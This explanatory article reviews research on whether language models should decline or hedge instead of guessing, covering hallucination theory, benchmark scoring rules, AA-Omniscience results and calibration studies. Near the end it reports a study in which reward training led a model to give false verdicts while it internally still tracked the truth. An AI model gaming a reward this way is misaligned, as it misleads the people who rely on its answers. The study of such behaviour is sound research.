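# Should AI systems abstain or express uncertainty instead of always answering?

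## The question, and what theory says about guessing

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude hallucinate even on questions that look easy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that confidently gave three different titles for one researcher's PhD dissertation, all of them wrong.

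A careful person would have declined to answer. Researchers call this abstention, and it usually means saying "I don't know". A model that hedges still gives an answer but adds "I'm not certain" or "about 60% likely", and the reader may act on the answer and ignore the warning. A hedge is useful only if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

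The case for more abstaining and hedging is that it leaves people with fewer false beliefs. An "I don't know" gives someone a reason to look elsewhere, which a confident but made-up answer does not. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

The argument against abstaining is that people also get fewer useful answers. Some of the answers a cautious model withholds would have been right, and a system that declines too often isn't worth using. Expressing uncertainty doesn't help much either if the model's stated confidence is unreliable, because "90% sure" is then misleading too. The dispute is therefore mostly about when models should decline to answer, and whether they can recognize those cases.

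Theory can work out which behaviour a scoring rule rewards, and which errors to expect from the way developers train models.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Most popular tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and give abstentions zero, the same score as wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues analyzed the consequences of this scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They revised the argument for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

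If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, a guess can never score below an abstention, and on average it scores higher if it has any chance of being right. Some guess always has a chance, because the list of plausible answers is finite and at least one of them is correct, so they cannot all have probability zero. Kalai and colleagues call this proof trivial, though its consequences are less so. On a thousand questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that picks a date every time scores about three points and makes about 997 false statements, yet it outscores a model that always declines and makes no false statements.

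Deducting points for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, the error penalty. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × L

The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold, t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when p is above t. The *Nature* paper uses four penalties, which give the following results for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

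| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score if a 60%-sure model answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | decline |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | decline |

(The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. That is a misprint: its own formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives 3.)

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by awarding t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the model that is 60% sure scores an average of 0.6 by answering and 0.75 by abstaining, so it should still abstain.

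India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used such penalties, and the candidates knew the rule. Kalai and colleagues want to tell models the rule too, by writing the penalty into the question, which they call an open rubric. They argue that no single penalty suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot. If a test hides its penalty, a model tuned for one level of caution loses to a more or less cautious one when the penalty changes. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets one model do best at every level by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

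This theory describes what a score-maximiser should do. Whether benchmark scores made real models guess is a separate, empirical question. Kalai and colleagues propose that they did, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by how the resulting models score. That is plausible, but they state it in the *Nature* paper without measuring it, and OpenAI grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A theorem can't show how large the effect is; that would require comparing models that developers had built and selected under different scoring rules. Some of the guessing also starts before benchmarks have any influence.

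### Why a base model makes things up

Developers build an assistant by first pretraining a model to predict text from a huge corpus, which produces a base model, and then turning the base model into an assistant through post-training. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes a model towards certain errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Their proof treats the model as a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two categories.

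The model of guessing uses a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each group. The base model has some probability of generating each text, and err is the total probability that it generates an error.

Now use the same model for a different job. Flip a coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution, which by assumption contains only valid texts. On tails, draw an error at random from E. The task is to judge whether the text is valid. The base model can do this with no further training: call the text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. (1/|E| is what each error would get if the model spread all its output evenly over the errors.) The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem connects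 the two jobs:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to all the texts above the 1/|E| line and the total that the training distribution assigns to those same texts.

The factor of 2 appears in both ways the classifier can go wrong. First, it may accept an error as valid. The coin-flip test draws any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each error above the line with probability greater than 1/|E|, so that error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Second, the classifier may reject a valid text. Suppose 10% of the training distribution lies below the line. The coin flip halves that, adding 5 percentage points to err_iiv. If δ is small, the model also puts about 10% of its own output below the line. Valid texts make up only a little of this output,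 because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest is errors, which therefore add nearly 10 percentage points to err, about twice the 5 added to err_iiv.

For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining tends to keep δ small as well. Its objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the responses above the line too much or too little total probability, scaling them all up or down would improve its score, and training makes such simple adjustments.

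The remaining term, err_iiv, depends on how learnable the facts are. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell right from wrong and rarely errs. Counting letters is also learnable, but only with a suitable model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and got 1. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier does better than chance on a birthday that never appears in the training data. This puts err_iiv close to one half, and the bound approaches an error rate of 100%.

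*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how many facts are missing from the training data, using a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collection are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species missing from the collection is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday facts from the same source will be new, and a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may have memorised every fact that appears once, but the share of such facts is still an estimate of how much the data left out.

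The exact bound is somewhat looser. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least the share of one-off facts minus three terms: δ, a term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 0.12, which is more than half of a 20% bound. With a billion, it is about 0.005.

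Putting plenty of "I don't know" into the training text does not fix the problem, because a model can learn how often to abstain without learning to abstain when it lacks the answer. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs such a model, which is perfectly calibrated and memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

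The result does not explain some well-known hallucinations, such as invented references to books and articles. Real publications appear many times, in CVs, indexes and other papers' bibliographies, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary. They suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts of six items each (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year), and varied how many facts appeared only once. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration,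 which also rose.

They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made T5-small less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%, which is consistent with the minus sign in front of δ. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The theory does not predict that reversal. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect, but in models far smaller than any commercial assistant, and they give no reliable rate to apply to those assistants. They are also not a fully independent check, because the listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", match Kalai and Vempala in initials and affiliation.

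### Two meanings of "calibrated"

"Calibrated language models must hallucinate" calls a base model calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to text match how often such text occurs. People who want models to express calibrated confidence mean something else, that a model's confidence in an answer should match the chance that the answer is right. The theorem is therefore not bad news for them.

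In the earlier example of a birthday missing from the data, a base model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated in the theorem's sense. But when it generates text, it picks one of those dates at random and states it as flatly as it would state Einstein's birthday, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. A system could instead use the same probabilities to report that its best guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, or to decline to answer. Either response would satisfy the reformers, and neither presents a falsehood as fact.

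This also explains why Kalai and colleagues write in the *Nature* paper that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". They mean the probabilities a model assigns to text. An assistant that holds back its guesses no longer reproduces the frequencies of its training text, and post-training does appear to worsen calibration in practice.

Calibrated confidence does not guarantee good answers. A model that is always wrong has zero calibration error if it gives every answer 0% confidence. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose a different target, behavioural calibration. The model should answer if its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and decline otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at several thresholds, without asking it for a percentage.

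### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Several theorems seem to imply that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the most sweeping one in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing from the theory of computation. They list every model in some enumerable class and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a variant of the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many.

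The proof is sound, but it concerns a "truth" constructed to defeat the models, and it counts any mismatch with the one correct output as hallucination. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it explains practical failures. An infinite set of questions can still be vanishingly rare in practice, as with questions longer than a million words, which nobody asks. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given a suitable algorithm and enough training data of good enough quality. The data is not good enough for one-off facts, and Suzuki and colleagues place Kalai and Vempala's setting outside their scope.

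Another line of work finds a trade-off between validity and breadth. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees only valid sentences from an unknown language and gets no feedback on errors. According to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, the learner can eventually generate new sentences that are all valid, even though identifying the language is impossible, but it gives up coverage to do so. Kalai and colleagues summarise this result together with a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas. They report that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range.

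Kalai and colleagues offer a simple counterexample to the idea that hallucination is inevitable. Their system answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. The pretraining bound still holds, because the system doesn't try to match the distribution of text and so has a large δ. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Even Xu and colleagues restrict their claim to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data, and note that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

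The counterexample works, but a lookup table is useful only for questions that somebody anticipated. Das and Srivastava show how strict the condition for avoiding hallucination is within Kalai and Vempala's framework. In their terms, a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Suppose the world contains at most K facts, there are |U| unseen statements, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. Then any given unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, which is tiny. A model that innovates at all therefore almost certainly hallucinates too, even if it is not calibrated, so only a model that never goes beyond its data avoids hallucination entirely.

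That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are indistinguishable. The assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it is false for arithmetic. The calculator in the counterexample produces correct sums that nobody stored, because a rule determines each answer. So the loss of usefulness varies with the kind of question. A model can go beyond its training data without guessing when answers follow from rules or from documents it can consult. For arbitrary facts that the model can't look up, declining to answer loses almost no usefulness, because a guess would nearly always be wrong.

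The losses are largest in between, where a model has partial knowledge. If a model is 60% likely to be right on each of a hundred questions, declining them all avoids about 40 false answers but also loses about 60 correct ones. Declining is the better choice at a penalty of 3 but not at a penalty of 1. The theorems do not determine the penalty, and they assume that the model's 60% estimate is accurate.

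## What benchmarks show about guessing and declining

Abstention has only recently become a prominent remedy for hallucination. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Its chapter on factuality mostly recommends ways to get more answers right: fine-tuning models on expert documents and human feedback, letting them retrieve documents before answering, giving them calculators and citation databases, checking their output against fixed rules, and prompting them to work in steps and look back for mistakes. The chapter does not list declining to answer as a remedy, and it mentions telling users when the system is uncertain in only one clause, in a passage about making models easier to understand.

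The chapter calls a system factual if it "refrains from outputting false statements", and a system that never answered would meet that standard. But the chapter's main evidence is about accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. At the end of 2024, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's top model got even half of them right. (The chapter credits SimpleQA to Google, but OpenAI made it.) That accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many of the other responses were false and how many admitted ignorance.

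AAAI also surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Around 60% of those who answered on this topic doubted that researchers would soon solve factuality or trustworthiness. AAAI asked about six ways to improve factuality, which did not include abstention. New neural network architectures had the most support, at 73%.

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. That forecast failed. In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of hard factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that all but three models were wrong more often than right. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, still listed preventing false outputs as "AI's toughest problem".

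### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks featured on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs and scores an honest "I couldn't fix this" the same as a broken fix. The exception, WildBench, uses AI graders to score chat responses out of ten. "I don't know" may still score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

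Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and larger collections include tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. Giving no credit for abstaining also does less harm in some fields than in others. Artificial Analysis points out that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work, whereas a model should never make up a fact.

SimpleQA shows how much grading matters for factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on its 4,326 questions, first with each question alone and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

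| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. GPT-5-mini moves ahead at a penalty of only about 0.08 points per wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues published an earlier comparison in 2025 that showed the same pattern. In it, o4-mini got 24% of questions right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

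The bottom row of the table gives an estimate of how many correct answers GPT-5-mini lost by being cautious. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more of every hundred questions, getting about 6 of them right and 56 wrong. So roughly one in ten of the answers it had held back would have been right, compared with 43% of those it volunteered. It was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong, though with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would still have scored higher by declining every question.

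### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues also tested their proposed reform, the open rubric, again using SimpleQA and four frontier models of the time. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". They asked whether a developer who looked only at the scores would want to adopt this safeguard.

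Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
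| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary grading, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. It raises every score when the prompt states the rule.

The table provides stronger evidence for using penalties than for stating them. A hidden penalty of 1 is enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models. Stating that penalty adds only 0.02 to 0.05 to scores with the check, although it helps GPT-5 and Grok 4 considerably more without the check. In the "no penalty" column, the rule is never to abstain, so the gains come from using the check to pick the better of the two answers, not from declining.

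At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. The models generally declined more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is direct evidence that stating a threshold in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will apply it accurately.

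The experiment can't show whether developers would respond to the new scores, since nobody trained or selected a model with them. The check also needs three calls to the model for each question, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes twice.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined more closely whether models follow a stated threshold. Moon, an independent researcher, tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from two trivia datasets. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the time on average. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

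The models were reacting to the extra line's mention of abstaining and hardly at all to the threshold. The line alone, with no scoring rule in the prompt, raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter threshold also lowered abstention slightly.

Models that already decline 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 have little room to decline more, so Moon points to four other open models that declined between 38% and 66% of the time with the extra line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, one version reversed itself on 40% of the questions, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. The average across versions was 13.5%. A model that followed the rule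 using a fixed estimate of its chance of being correct could not make such reversals.

To supply the missing estimate, Moon also showed the model its own earlier answer with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice in the abstract, with no question attached.

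The threshold can also be applied outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and released only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this released 46% of the answers, compared with only 7% under the "I abstain" prompt, and 71% of the released answers were right. But the method depended on good calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia dataset and applied it to the other, more obscure one, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question.

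These results come from small models. Moon's near-zero effect probably doesn't apply to the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment, which did react to the threshold, though too weakly. In frontier models too, a high abstention rate can come from the wording of the prompt, so testers have to vary the stakes to find out whether a model adjusts to them.

### AA-Omniscience and its latest scores

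The best-known current test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and an abstention scores 0. The resulting index runs from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The model abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest of those questions.

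In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for the new version, and models answer them without web search or other tools. There is little sign that developers have trained on the questions the company has published. Across 86 models, the average score on those questions was within 0.2 points of the score on the private ones.

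Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, at 68%. Its index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. About one in four of its answers was false, but its hallucination rate was about 70% because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 32% of questions it didn't get right.

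Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declines far more often. It had the top index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. The table uses these rounded shares to compare the two models at different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score, penalty 0 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
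| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 44 |

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Fable is the better model when a wrong answer loses less than about half a point, for instance when the user can check the answer in a few seconds. Gemini is better when the penalty is higher, and at a penalty of three points it leads by about 42 points per hundred questions. Gemini also took first place in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking when Google released it in October, so its caution doesn't come from general weakness (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

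A model with a low hallucination rate can also have fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its index was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the old version, 1.0. The newer model was more willing to answer. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4%, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the index did not change. The newer model would rank higher on accuracy alone, but it would score lower than Fable 5 if wrong answers carried a penalty of 3.

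Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its main Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But a 5% weight does little to deter guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026 and still ranked second on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

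The weighting can also slightly lower a model's score when it replaces an "I don't know" with a correct answer. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, a model with Fable 5.1's results learns the answer to one it used to decline. Its accuracy rises from 68% to 69%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers are now out of 31 questions it didn't get right, instead of 32, so its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 71%, which subtracts 0.11 points. A fixed deduction for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

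### What short questions leave out

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use questions with one short, checkable answer, which makes grading easy and fairly reliable. SimpleQA did contain duplicate questions and wrong answer keys, so in 2025 Google DeepMind removed the duplicates, corrected the keys, and released 1,000 of the questions as SimpleQA Verified. On a sample of these, all four finished small models in Moon's study again scored lower than they would have by always declining, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

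Long answers are harder to grade. A page of medical advice may contain thirty claims, of which twenty-seven are right, and the best response might be to leave out two of the others and hedge the third. None of the grades "right", "wrong" and "declined" fits that response. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and say that tests should also handle phrases such as "I would guess". Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks partly address this problem. One of them tests long answers based on a supplied document, and a response fails if it makes unsupported claims or is too evasive to meet the user's request. Others cover web search, images and recall from memory. When the full set came out in December 2025, no model scored above 70% overall.

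A model with search can look up a fact it lacks instead of guessing or declining. A high hallucination rate without tools may therefore overstate how often the same model misleads people when it can search. The rate is still informative, because a model has to detect that it lacks a fact before it will search, and needs enough background knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user plainly means the Model Context Protocol. Search can also introduce errors. AAAI warns that a system drawing on the whole web may repeat false information and even satire.

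The error rates don't transfer directly to everyday use. Test designers choose questions that current models find hard, since easy ones can't separate the models, and Artificial Analysis removed questions from its own test for that reason. A model that is wrong on 22% of AA-Omniscience questions is probably wrong much less often about the things most people ask. Nearly all of these questions also have an answer, so they don't test whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions, as AbstentionBench does. Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model has to work out how much a mistake would matter. Kalai and colleagues accept that prompts without a scoring rule are closer to real use.

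## What training experiments show about models judging their own uncertainty

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both ask for honesty about uncertainty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In one of the Spec's examples, a model that can't recall a cryptographic hash should recommend a tool that computes it, and giving a wrong hash prefaced by "I believe it's" is a violation. Declining too early, such as by answering a hard competition problem with "This question is too hard for me", is also a violation, whereas admitting failure after real attempts is only a minor fault. By default, models should use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages. OpenAI revised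 the Spec in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have, so needless hedging also fails this standard.

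OpenAI's ranking implies an error penalty above zero but doesn't specify its size, so it doesn't settle whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. The ranking is also a statement of intent, so it can't show that training produces the intended behaviour. To behave as intended, a model needs some internal signal of whether its answer is right, and training has to connect that signal to the model's output.

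### Do models carry information about their own correctness?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had a model propose an answer to a question, then showed it both and asked whether the answer was true or false. The self-rating, called P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next word, so the model never has to state a number. These ratings were informative about whether the answers were correct, and larger models did better. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were poorly calibrated there.

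Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied P(True) to a newer open model, Qwen3-14B. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen wrong answer 78% of the time on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 65% of the time on a second dataset, NQ-Open. This percentage, usually written as a number between 0 and 1, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The rest of this section calls it the ranking score. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

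The P(True) ratings were better at ranking answers than at estimating the probability that each was correct. Terven and colleagues released only the TriviaQA answers whose raw P(True) exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. On average, this filter released 71% of the answers, and 36% of those were wrong. After they calibrated the ratings on 500 questions with known answers, as Moon did, the same filter released 20%, and 23% of those were wrong.

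In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They found internal "can't answer" features that are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched those features on for Batkin, the model made up an answer, saying that he plays chess.

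That intervention is causal evidence, though it comes from a few traced examples in one model. It also suggests how some hallucinations arise. If a model has seen a name often enough to recognize it but has learned little about the person, recognizing it can switch off the default and leave the model to guess the fact the user wants.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that developers design language models to produce human-like text rather than to convey truth, so even a model's correct statements are bullshit in this sense. They object to calling a model's errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives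 the world and has misperceived it.

The P(True) results refute the charge that nothing inside a model tracks the truth. But Frankfurt's definition of bullshit is about what governs speech, and someone who knows the facts can still bullshit. The evidence is mixed on whether a model's knowledge governs what it says. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a signal related to knowledge did control whether the model answered. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the opposite case. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles, rewarding the verdict "derivable" even without a proof. In some runs, the model ended up giving that verdict on at least 80% of the puzzles where it was false. Yet a simple classifier of the model's internal activations, fitted before this training, could still distinguish those puzzles from the derivable ones, so the model still had the information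 but the reward had trained it not to use it in its verdicts.

So a model's training affects how much its output depends on the truth. The philosophers' argument also depends on whether a model can have aims or concerns at all, which these experiments cannot settle.

### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability that GPT-4 assigned to its chosen option on multiple-choice exam questions with how often that option was right. For the base model the two nearly match, with an average gap, called the calibration error, of 0.007. After post-training the gap is 0.074, about ten times as large.

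Miscalibration caused by RLHF can be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature. A model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing every score by a temperature greater than 1 makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps their order. With two options, for example, a temperature of 2.5 turns 98% into 83%. RLHF had made the models overconfident, but they had kept most of the information about which answers were more likely to be right.

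*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released every intermediate stage. Confident errors made up 0.28% of responses from the base model, 1.16% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 3.83% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. This share would also rise if the model became more confident in all its answers, so the increase doesn't prove that the model lost information about which answers were likely to be wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can repair calibration that reinforcement learning has degraded, reaching a calibration error of 0.034. The fine-tuning data included tasks in which the model evaluated its own answers, which may be why fine-tuning helped there and not in Tülu 3.

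The result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, measuring confidence from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. One version had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Before this version began reasoning, its confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average ranking score of 0.32, against 0.59 for the original model. After it finished reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the four. Taking the most common answer among many attempts gave 57.4% accuracy, and keeping only the most confident tenth of the attempts before the vote raised this to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of a version trained on worked solutions from 59.8%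 to 54.4%. A system that can abstain might therefore do better to let a model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning attempt the problem before deciding whether to release the answer.

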